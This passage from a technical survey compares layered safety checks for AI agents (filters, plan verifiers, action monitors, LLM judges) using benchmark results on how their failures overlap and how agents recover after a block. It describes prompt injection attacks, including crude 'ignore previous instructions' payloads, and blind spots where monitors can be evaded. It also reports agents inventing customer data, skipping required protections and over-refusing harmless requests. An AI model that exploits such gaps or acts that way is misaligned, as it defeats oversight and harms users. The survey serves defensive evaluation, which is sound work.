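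A kernel check like ActPlane's could stop this leak. If someone has labelled the payroll file, the script takes on the label when it reads the file, and a rule can then block the script from connecting to the upload service. ActPlane labels files by path and does not inspect their contents, so a salary list saved in an unexpected place would still get out. The kernel check also cannot allow a private upload while blocking a public link, because both are encrypted requests to the same service.

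AgentBouncer could make that distinction. Its proxy decrypts the request that makes the link public, and its language model can compare the request with the user's instruction to email a summary. Joos and Pradel did not test a case like C, in which there is no attacker and the agent makes an ordinary mistake. Most of the attacks that AgentBouncer missed used steps that looked harmless, and every step of case C looks harmless too.

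## How much protection the layers give together

Developers use several checks because a later one may stop what an earlier one misses. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every check lets some unsafe work through.
2. Different checks let different unsafe work through.
3. The extra false blocks and costs are bearable.
4. A combination of checks is therefore worth having.

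The measurements so far leave little doubt that every check misses something. It is harder to tell whether different checks miss different things, because developers usually test each check by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards for language models without having measured how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

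*Safeguarding AI Agents* (Domkundwar, NS and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, tested several ways to protect a customer support agent, including a filter around the whole agent and a safety check between all its steps. It scored the safety of the agent's responses from 0 to 3. With GPT-4o, the average on malicious text prompts was 1.87 without protection, 2.94 with the filter and 3.0 with the checks between steps. These results reveal little about how much protection the layers give together, because the test had only 21 prompts and the filter left almost no room for improvement.

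### The verdicts on the five invoice cases

The table lists the likely verdicts on the five invoice cases. It splits case E in two because the result depends on whether the user mentions the fraud.

| Case | Language filter | Plan verifier | Fixed rules on calls | Model judging calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: user asks for a forged invoice | Probably catches it | Rules miss it; a model given the request may catch it | Miss it unless they can compare purchase orders | Catches it only with a rule against fraud |
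| B: hidden instruction to mail bank statements | Depends on the wording | Can catch it if the agent submits its new plan | Catch it if the recipient is not in the contacts | Probably catches it |
| C: payroll file on a public link | Misses it | Can catch it with a rule about payroll data | Can catch it with a record of earlier calls | Has a good chance |
| D: invented address | Misses it | Usually misses it | Catch it by searching the contacts | Can't tell without the lookup result |
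| E: supplier list for a fraud the user mentions | Probably catches it | Rules miss it; a model given the request may catch it | Miss it | Catches it only with a rule against fraud |
| E: the same, but the user keeps quiet | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it |

Each of cases A to D has at least one check that can catch it, but no single check can catch all four, which supports the idea that different checks miss different things. In the last row, however, every check fails for the same reason. The plan and the calls are the same as in an honest run, so another plan verifier or action monitor would have no additional evidence to use.

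Many of the better verdicts also depend on someone having written the right rule. If nobody in the office thinks to write one for payroll data, the plan verifier and the fixed rules will probably both miss case C. Soteria has this weakness by design because its verifier and monitor enforce the same formulas. The monitor can stop an agent that departs from its plan, as the ablation showed, but it can't make up for a missing formula.

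### From separate miss rates to a joint one

Suppose the filter misses 20% of unsafe tasks, the plan verifier 30% and the action monitor 10%. All three percentages must be shares of the same set of tasks.

If the errors are independent, one check's miss says nothing about whether the next will miss too. The share of unsafe tasks that gets past all three is then

$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.006$$

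or 0.6%. If the errors overlap completely, every task that the monitor misses also gets past the filter and the verifier. The joint miss rate is then 10%, the same as for the monitor alone, and the other two checks contribute nothing but false blocks and costs.

Most real combinations probably lie between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed use a standard formula for two checks. If their miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the joint miss rate is

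$$P = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of check $i$'s misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is zero if they are independent. For the filter and the monitor, independence gives 2%. A modest correlation of 0.3 raises that to 5.6%. The highest correlation possible with these two miss rates is about 0.67, which gives the full 10%.

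A few cases that defeat every check are enough to produce such a correlation. Suppose that 5% of unsafe tasks either look exactly like honest ones, as in the last row of the table, or act through a route that no check covers. Suppose the three checks make independent errors on the other 95%, and their overall miss rates are still 20%, 30% and 10%. The joint miss rate is then 5.2%, almost nine times the 0.6% obtained by multiplying the three rates. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% that no check could catch, so improving any of the three would barely reduce it.

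### A filter and a monitor on AgentDojo

LlamaFirewall, Meta's guardrail system for agents, is a simple test case because two of its parts have been measured both separately and together. The first, Prompt Guard 2, classifies text from users and tools. The second, AlignmentCheck, is a language model that audits the agent as it works. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, it compares the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the user's original goal and stops the agent if they diverge from that goal. LlamaFirewall also has a scanner for insecure code.

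Meta tested the two parts on AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks Liu used. Its tool results contain planted instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) explains that AgentDojo measures attack success as the share of runs in which the agent carries out the planted task, and separately measures how often the agent completes the user's own task.

*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports these results:

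| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

The unguarded agent already resisted most attacks, so the calculation should start from the 17.6% that worked. Prompt Guard 2 let through about 43% of those and AlignmentCheck about 16%. If their misses were independent, the attacks that got past both would be

$$17.6\% \times \frac{7.5}{17.6} \times \frac{2.9}{17.6} \approx 1.2\%$$

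If Prompt Guard 2 had stopped only attacks that AlignmentCheck also stopped, the combined attack success rate would have been 2.9%. The measured rate was 1.75%, which is closer to what independence predicts but still about 40% higher. Prompt Guard 2 stopped 57% of the attacks that worked on the unguarded agent, but only 40% of those that got past AlignmentCheck. The calculation assumes that the same attacks would succeed if Meta ran the test again, which is only roughly true of language models.

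The protection lowered the agent's task success rate from 47.7% to 42.7%, so the agent failed about one in ten of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

AgentDojo is an imperfect measure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found flawed success metrics and programming errors in a group of benchmarks that includes it. In the same study, a defence that only trims each tool's inputs and cleans its outputs had zero attack success or the lowest rate on all four benchmarks tested. A very low attack rate on AgentDojo may therefore reflect weak attacks as much as a strong defence. Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than results on fixed test sets suggest.

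LlamaFirewall did much worse in a later test by other researchers. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six other benchmarks, most of which involve several agents working together. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, it reduced attack success from 27.1% to 22.1%, a cut of 18%, compared with 90% on AgentDojo. With two other models, the cuts were 22% and 45%. The comparison is a little unfair because some of these attacks are unlike anything LlamaFirewall was built to stop, and because Kachuee and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on Llama 4 Scout, whereas Meta used the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Even so, the figure of 1.75% doesn't carry over to other settings.

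### Fixed rules and models on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) contains the most direct test of independence for action monitors. Yang gave AgentTrust's fixed rules and four language models acting as judges 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough that a monitor should block them.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, close to the measured 1.3%, or seven actions. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent misses would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2%, or 29 actions, got past.

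Yang turns such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, the number is

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

For the two judges, $n = \ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, $n$ is about 2.1, so the pair protects at least as well as two independent layers.

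A check's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much protection it added to the other checks. Yang added rules for cloud services, which lowered the fixed rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The new rules gave no extra protection when three judges were already in place, because the judges already caught the same actions. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught a few that the judges missed.

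The size of the rules' advantage depends on how one counts "review", the verdict that sends an action to a person. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the missed actions that the rules or the fourth judge would catch. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22 when reviews counted as misses, compared with 31 and 21 when reviews counted as catches. The first count is probably closer to practice, because people in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them.

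The near-perfect independence of rules and judges may not hold for actions the rules haven't been adjusted to handle. AgentTrust's developers had tuned the rules on 300 of these actions and patched them after failures on another 630. The remaining 189 covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud permissions and databases, and the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions among them. The overlap between the rules and the judges on these 189 was about halfway between independence and complete overlap. An office that installs ready-made rules is more likely to see results like these, at least until someone adapts the rules to its work.

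### Why models make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

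Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across different companies and architectures. Replacing two weak judges in a safety system with two strong ones may therefore lower both miss rates while making the remaining misses overlap more.

These percentages don't translate directly into joint miss rates. Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models got wrong, and asked whether the answers matched. A judge can be wrong about a dangerous action in only one way, by calling it safe, so two judges that are both wrong always match. The protection from layering depends on how often both judges err on the same action, which Yang measured. Kim and colleagues' study still makes Yang's result less surprising, because it shows that models from different companies often go wrong in similar ways.

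Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A model that monitors an agent could fail in the same way. If both treat the label "staging" as proof that a volume holds no live data, the monitor will approve the deletion.

Giving the checks different evidence should reduce such overlap. In case B, a paragraph in an invoice may be worded so much like a bookkeeping procedure that a filter misses it. Three more judges that read the same paragraph may well miss it too. A monitor like auto mode's never receives the paragraph, so its wording can't affect the monitor directly.

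Checks can make different errors even when they see the same evidence. Yang's rules and judges all received the same text, and their misses hardly overlapped on familiar actions. A rule that searches for a pattern and a model that interprets meaning fail for different reasons. Withholding evidence also weakens a check, as in case D, where the monitor can't verify the address without the lookup result. It makes sense to compare pairs of checks that a developer could actually install, testing them together on the same unsafe tasks.

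### Layers that specialise

Checks built for different kinds of attack can also complement each other. MAS-Guard, which Kachuee and colleagues built at Oracle, protects systems of one or more agents with three groups of checks. Local checks use a language model to look for injected instructions and for tool calls the user didn't ask for. Semantic checks use a language model to compare the messages between agents with a written description of each agent's role. Fixed checks enforce rules about which agents may communicate, in what format and with what capabilities.

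The table shows attack success rates with GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent. The last column shows the rate expected if the layers missed attacks independently, calculated as for LlamaFirewall. The table omits a sixth benchmark because its attacks almost never worked on this model.

| Benchmark | No guard | Local checks | Semantic checks | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
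| AgentLeak | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 44.6% | 15.0% | 36.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| OverThink | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TAMAS | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| All six benchmarks | 27.1% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

Across all six benchmarks combined, the local and semantic checks together did better than would be expected if the two groups were independent. They did not beat that expectation on any single benchmark, and they fell somewhat short of it on AgentLeak and Agent Security Bench. The combined result exceeds it because the two groups are strong on different benchmarks.

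In the OverThink benchmark, the attacker hides an unrelated puzzle in a retrieved document so that the model wastes computation solving it. The local checks stopped every such attack, while the semantic checks stopped none because Kachuee and colleagues had not set any up for that benchmark. In one TAMAS run, an attacker posing as a director changed a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The local checks let the request through, but the semantic checks blocked it because it was outside the agent's authority.

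Specialisation of this kind is a good reason to combine checks, even if their errors aren't independent. The benefit depends on which attacks an office faces. The semantic checks would add nothing if it faced only attacks like OverThink's, and the local checks would add almost nothing if it faced the attacks in ACIArena.

MAS-Guard's fixed checks added much less than Yang's fixed rules. They reduced attack success from 27.1% to 26.4% by themselves, and from 5.1% to 4.8% when the other checks were already running. Most attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and available tools, so they passed the fixed checks. AgentTrust's rules instead check the action itself for dangerous content. Combining rules with a model therefore doesn't make the layers independent unless the rules cover dangers the model misses.

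The semantic checks worked from more precise policies than most companies could provide. A language model wrote these policies from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. For AgentLeak, the policy for each case listed exactly which data the agent was allowed to share. A company with vaguer policies can expect the checks to miss more.

### The Swiss cheese model

Safety engineers often explain layered protection with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed for industrial accidents. Each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. For an agent, the slices are the language filter, the plan verifier and the action monitor. The monitor may still catch an injected instruction that the filter misses.

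The picture shows why imperfect checks can be useful together, but some requests are hard for almost every safeguard, so the holes are less random than the picture implies. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. They ran an automated attack against each defence for 100 harmful requests and compared which requests it succeeded on. As a baseline, they ran the attack twice with no defence. The results of those two runs had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of defences had a correlation clearly above that baseline. Among the pairs that did not include the separate guard model, accounting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association.

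The defences failed on similar requests, but there was little sign that their designs were the cause. The attack also wrote new prompts for each defence, so two defences that failed on the same request may have failed on different prompts. Yang had a similar problem with the judges. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of their overlap, depending on the method of calculation, and the data did not show which estimate was right.

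The layers also affect one another. If a filter removes an invoice, the agent may write a different plan for the plan verifier to check. Testing each layer separately can therefore give a misleading picture of how well they work together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven defences at once, more attacks succeeded than expected from the separate results, in every comparison with enough data to tell.

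The Swiss cheese model leaves out the harm an added layer can do by blocking safe actions. It also leaves out actions that bypass all the layers, which another check on the same route would not stop.

### False blocks add up

A task that passes through several checks can fail at any of them, at any step. An action monitor that wrongly stops 0.5% of safe actions would interrupt about 22% of safe 50-action tasks at least once, if its errors are independent.

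Suppose that the filter also interrupts 5% of sound tasks and the plan verifier 7%. If all these errors are independent, the three checks together wrongly interrupt about 31% of sound tasks at least once. If the filter and the verifier only ever stopped tasks that the monitor would have stopped anyway, the total would stay at the monitor's 22%. Checks that make the same mistakes therefore interrupt fewer sound tasks, although they also add less protection.

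Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the adjustable defences in their stack so that each would block just 1% of ordinary instructions. The complete stack refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, more than the 60% expected from measuring each defence separately. Some of these prompts were harmless counterparts to the harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower. But a developer who had checked only the individual thresholds would not have expected the stack to refuse so many harmless prompts.

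Such losses are avoidable. When there were no attacks, MAS-Guard reduced task success only from 50.0% to 48.4% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and by less with the other two agents. Kachuee and colleagues had tuned the prompts of its local checks to keep false positives at or below 1% on separate data. Several rival guards stopped more attacks on some benchmarks but badly disrupted ordinary tasks. One blocked a harmless trivia search for the name of the Zodiac killer, and the agent gave no answer.

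A developer can also trade misses for false blocks by changing how the verdicts combine. The table shows this for one check that misses 20% of unsafe actions and stops 5% of safe ones, and another that misses 10% and stops 1%, assuming their errors are independent.

| Rule for combining the verdicts | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 2% | 6% |
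| Both checks must agree to block | 28% | 0.05% |

MAS-Guard follows the strictest verdict, so any of its checks can block an action and their miss rates multiply. Auto mode's miss rates don't multiply, because its second stage can overrule its first. Auto mode therefore lets more dangerous actions through in return for fewer interruptions, and people sometimes obscure this difference by describing both designs as layers of defence.

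### Running the cheap checks first

The usual advice is to run cheap checks before expensive ones. How much this saves depends on what the cheap check is allowed to decide. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of the two checks, and $s$ the share of actions that go on to the second. The average cost per action is

$$c_1 + s\,c_2$$

Suppose a set of rules takes 0.2 milliseconds to check an action and a language model takes 1.2 seconds, as with NEXUS and GPT-4o. If the rules can only block, and they block 1% of actions, the other 99% still go to the model, so the average time falls by only 1%. If the rules can also approve 90% of actions as plainly harmless, only 9% go to the model and the average falls to about 0.11 seconds. Most of the time saved comes from early approval, but the model never checks any dangerous action that the rules approve.

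Skipping checks that have nothing to examine carries less risk. MAS-Guard's local layer chooses which checks to run by the type of event. One check runs only on what the user types, and another only on tool results. The third tests whether a tool call fits the user's intent, and it runs only if at least one proposed call is not labeled read-only. The checks that apply run at the same time, so the agent waits only for the slowest one.

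In the monthly invoice summary with 20 invoices, the agent lists the folder, opens the 20 files, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email. This makes 23 tool calls and 23 results, and the user's message brings the total to 47 events. If every tool except the email tool has the read-only label, MAS-Guard's local layer makes 25 model calls. It checks the user's message, the 23 results and the email call once each. Running all three checks on every event would take 141 calls.

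The saving depends on correct labels. If a developer marks a tool as read-only when it can also share files, the intent check will never run on it. As a precaution, MAS-Guard treats any tool without a label as one that can change things. But if the checks on a message between agents exceed their time limit, which was 45 seconds in the experiments, the message goes through unchecked.

### Deciding whether to add a layer

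A developer who already has one check needs to know what a second check would catch among the tasks that get past the first. The second check's overall miss rate doesn't measure this, as Yang's cloud rules showed.

Suppose an office runs 10,000 tasks, ten of them unsafe, and its monitor misses one of the ten. A new filter that catches 40% of what the monitor misses, as Prompt Guard 2 did after AlignmentCheck, would prevent 0.4 harmful tasks on average. If the filter also interrupts 1% of sound tasks, it causes about 100 interruptions, or 250 for each harmful task it prevents. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to keep salaries off a public link, but it would not be worthwhile for a mistake that takes five minutes to repair.

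Lowering the filter's false-block rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of interruptions to about 25. Sending its flags to a second check could achieve this, though some attacks would be missed. The filter could also attach a warning to a suspicious document instead of stopping the task, as auto mode's filter does.

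## What happens to the task after a check blocks something

A check that blocks an unsafe email prevents some harm, but the accountant still has no invoice summary. The agent may then find a safe way to finish, give up, or reach the same goal in another unsafe way. Only finishing safely counts towards the safe success rate.

### The verifier tax study

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured these outcomes in 2,970 runs. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench three times under each of three designs. In the first, the model's tool calls ran unchecked. In the second, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier, judging every proposed action by general criteria before it ran. The third added the company's rules to the verifier's prompt. When the verifier rejected an action, the agent was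 told why and could revise its proposal, with up to three attempts per turn.

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, but few tasks ended in safe success.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, general verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
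| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. The agents averaged little more than one rejection per run, so most of the overhead probably comes from planning and checking every step.

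### Invented customer identifiers

Sah and colleagues looked for three kinds of violation: changing an account before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit approval, and using invented data. GPT-OSS-20B used invented data in 93.7% of its retail runs, and the audit found neither of the other two violations in retail. GLM-4-9B used invented data in 46% of its retail runs and 69% of its airline runs.

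In one unguarded run, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's system accepted the search. The benchmark counted the task as completed because it compares only the final state of the database with the correct one.

The verifier missed such inventions partly because its instructions were to approve any tool that searches for a customer, since the agent needs those tools to establish who the customer is. A search for an invented customer therefore passes, and if it finds an account, later changes to that account can look authorised. To catch the invention, the verifier would have to compare the name and postcode with everything the customer had typed, and a language model can easily skip this comparison when the call looks normal.

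Sah and colleagues propose having a program do the comparison and reject any identifier that does not come from an earlier tool result. They have not tested this. The program would also need to accept details the customer supplies, or the agent could not make its first lookup.

The 94% figure can't include most of the invented identifiers. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, and at least 625 of the 690 runs with a verifier must have contained invented data. If the verifier missed one instance in each of those runs, intercepting 94% of the total would have required about 10,000 rejections, but the whole study had roughly 2,500. The verifier was probably good at catching the violations its instructions described, but these did not include the most common one.

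### Whether blocking did the damage

Blocking did not help much, but the study doesn't show that it made things worse, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, safe success rose from one run in 150 to eight. That gain may come partly from the planner, which Sah and colleagues added together with the verifier.

Dantas and colleagues nevertheless summarise the finding by saying that enforcement reduces the safe success rate. They rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low" because it comes from a single, unreplicated study in a narrow domain. They also describe agents trying one invented identifier after another while the verifier blocks each attempt. Such loops were rare in the original data, where more than 95% of the rejections were isolated and only 28 runs reached three in a row.

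After a third rejection, the harness ran the agent's last proposal anyway. This would be a serious flaw in a real safety check, but it hardly affects the results because only one of the 28 runs then completed its task.

Sah and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from a block, but the agents they tested failed most tasks whether or not the verifier intervened. Their recovery rate is the percentage of runs with at least one intervention in which the agent still completed the task, safely or not. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks it was about 21%, close to the model's 23% on all airline tasks. Across both models, runs with rejections but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, and runs with neither succeeded 21.3% of the time. Runs with both succeeded only 7.7% of the time, though harder tasks may produce more rejections and more tool errors.

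Part of the gap between 94% and near zero arises because interception is a rate per proposal and safe success is a rate per task. If an agent makes ten non-compliant proposals during a task and the verifier has a 94% chance of catching each one, it catches all ten only 54% of the time, assuming independent errors. The verifier was also the same model as the agent, so the two were likely to share blind spots. A different model or a program might have caught more.

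The exact figures may also be unreliable. The paper's main example of a safe recovery is an airline run in which GPT-OSS-20B, after a rejection, correctly refused a refund and offered to transfer the customer to a person. Yet the reported safe success rate for that model and design is zero. Either the example comes from outside the main experiment or the audit classed a good run as unsafe. In a separate test with the same 15-turn limit, GPT-OSS-20B completed only 3.2% of retail tasks, compared with 20% to 21.5% in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, but it seems too large for that.

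### Stronger models

The near-zero result does not hold for stronger models. In *Soteria*'s tests, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guardrail had a safe success rate of 52% on airline tasks and 46.5% on retail tasks. Three other guardrails left the airline rate between 50% and 56% but lowered the retail rate to between 30% and 39%. *Soteria*, which gives the agent a plan to return to after a block, did much better on both.

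Some newer small models also do far better. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. Its monitor checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The unguarded agents completed 72.7% of the tasks. With the monitor blocking forbidden calls and explaining why, they completed 70.9% and broke none of the written rules. The drop could be chance ($p = 0.21$). The rules and tasks differ from those of the verifier tax study, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the results show that a monitor need not reduce safe success to almost nothing.

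However, even the strongest models sometimes act too early. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act, for example that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. On tasks that required one action, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code acted before it had all the required evidence in 39% of the runs in which it acted, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex did so in 46%. When they waited for the evidence, they carried out the action correctly 100% and 97% of the time, respectively.

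This suggests that a check that sends these models back for the missing evidence could help them a great deal. But Lin and colleagues did not test such a check, and the runs in which the models gathered the evidence unprompted may have been easier.

### Five responses to a violation

What the agent can do after a violation depends on what the check gives it.

| Response | What the harness needs | Main risk |
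|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Only the verdict | The user loses a legitimate task |
| Ask a person | Someone who can answer | The person approves without reading |
| Return a reason | The broken rule, ideally with a hint | The agent ignores or misreads it |
| Substitute a permitted action | A specific replacement | The replacement is not what the user wanted |
| Offer a verified route | A checked plan for the remaining steps | Circumstances have changed since the check |

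Real systems mix these responses, as NEXUS does with its four verdicts.

An agent should refuse when the request itself is harmful, as with the forged invoice in case A, or when no safe route exists. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why an agent should not always keep trying. The researchers deliberately made safeguards fail, such as a scan for sensitive data that must run before an upload. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent went on without the required protection. It often finished the job, so someone looking only at the result would not have noticed that the protection was missing.

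In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues recorded 97 violations in 288 runs without enforcement and none in 576 runs with it. In half of the enforced runs, the agent also got help finding a safe alternative, such as another way to back up a file before changing it. The benefit of this help varied between models. When a service had failed, it raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek Flash completed with the protections intact by 22.2 percentage points over blocking alone.

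Asking a person works best when that person has something the agent lacks. About a fifth of the calls that Sankar and colleagues' monitor stopped were changes the customer had not confirmed, so the natural remedy was to ask. Each confirmation covered one use of the exact call the customer had approved. A general request to approve a blocked command is less useful, because people approved many dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. *Sapien* (2026) describes a monitor that returns the denial to the agent instead, because asking the user would shift the burden of enforcement onto them.

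Sankar and colleagues also compared a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success was 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.13$).

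Many denied actions should never happen in any form, so a low recovery rate (9.1%, against a task success rate of 71%) does not necessarily mean that agents failed their tasks. In the telecom tasks, for instance, agents often tried to call tools that only the customer could use. An agent can finish such a task by doing something else.

In substitution, the safety system controls how a blocked call is corrected. Agent-C, for example, can make an open-weight model rewrite a rejected call until the call obeys the rules. Sankar and colleagues used a program that searches for a small change to a denied call, then proves that the rules allow the new version. It could repair 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument value, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs changed a refund's destination to the original payment method. The program ran only after the tasks had ended, so its effect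 on task success is unknown.

### Training a check to give usable feedback

Giving the agent a reason for a block helps only if the agent can act on it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model, Tri-Guard, to write feedback for the agent. Before each tool call, Tri-Guard writes a short analysis and chooses to proceed, update or refuse. "Update" is for a legitimate task that has gone wrong, usually because of a prompt injection. In that case, the harness adds the analysis to the agent's context, and the agent proposes a new action for Tri-Guard to check. If three rounds of revision produce no acceptable action, the run ends without executing the call, unlike in the verifier tax study.

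To build the training data, Sun and colleagues had agents use simulated tools to carry out tasks from a pool of 5,288. They labelled harmless runs "proceed", runs that followed an injected instruction "update", and runs with a harmful request "refuse". GPT-5.4 then wrote an analysis and a decision for each run. The researchers discarded answers whose decision didn't match the label and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the rest.

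Tri-Guard was tested with four agents, based on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The table shows average results on the Agent Security Bench (ASB) when the attack was in a tool result.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without the training | 5.4% | 26.5% | 53.2% |
| Tri-Guard | 7.8% | 72.7% | 16.1% |

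The untrained model stopped slightly more attacks, but often by making the agent abandon the user's task. When the attack was in the user's own message, Tri-Guard reduced attack success from 79.9% to 13.0% and raised task completion from 15.4% to 64.5%.

Sun and colleagues do not report how often runs completed the user's task safely, and a run can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. If safety only requires the attack to fail, their figures still set limits on the safe success rate. For attacks in tool results, 69% succeeded without a guard, so safe success was at most 31%. With Tri-Guard, 72.7% of runs completed the user's task and 7.8% of attacks succeeded, so safe success was at least 64.9%. This is good evidence that a check can improve the outcome of the whole task.

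However, the ASB attacks were crude. Each told the agent to ignore its previous instructions and use a particular tool, so the agent could recover by ignoring the attack and returning to the original task. In the verifier tax study, the agent often lacked something it needed, such as a customer's real identity. Tri-Guard's results on ASB provide little evidence about whether an agent can recover in that situation.

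Results were more mixed on AgentHarm, the benchmark of paired harmful and harmless tasks. Tri-Guard reduced the average harm score, which measures how much of the harmful tasks an agent completes, from 47.8 to 13.1 out of 100. But agents refused 12.5% to 19.3% of harmless requests with Tri-Guard, compared with at most 4% without it. For GPT-5.1, which already refused most harmful requests, a combined score for helpfulness and safety fell from 80.3 to 79.7. Tri-Guard also increased the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds with the Qwen3-32B agent.

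### Two ways to repair the invented address

In case D, the office agent looks up the accountant's address but puts an invented one in the email. Suppose the contacts rule blocks the call. The summary is ready, and only the recipient is wrong.

One option is to return a reason with the denial. Without one, the agent may try another invented address. "The recipient is not in the contacts" is better, but the agent could satisfy that rule by choosing any contact. The most useful message would be "The recipient does not match the address returned by the accountant lookup. Use that address." The agent can then correct the call, and the monitor checks it again before the email goes out. This requires another model call, and the agent may still get it wrong.

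The harness could instead copy the address from the lookup result into the call, which is faster. But the contacts rule alone is not enough to choose the replacement. A program that looked for the smallest permitted change might pick the contact whose address is spelled most like the invented one, perhaps a supplier, and correctly prove that the rule allows the email. The program must therefore also require that the address come from the accountant lookup.

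Even that condition isn't enough if the lookup returns two accountants, one of whom left the firm last year. The harness should then show the user both addresses and ask which to use.
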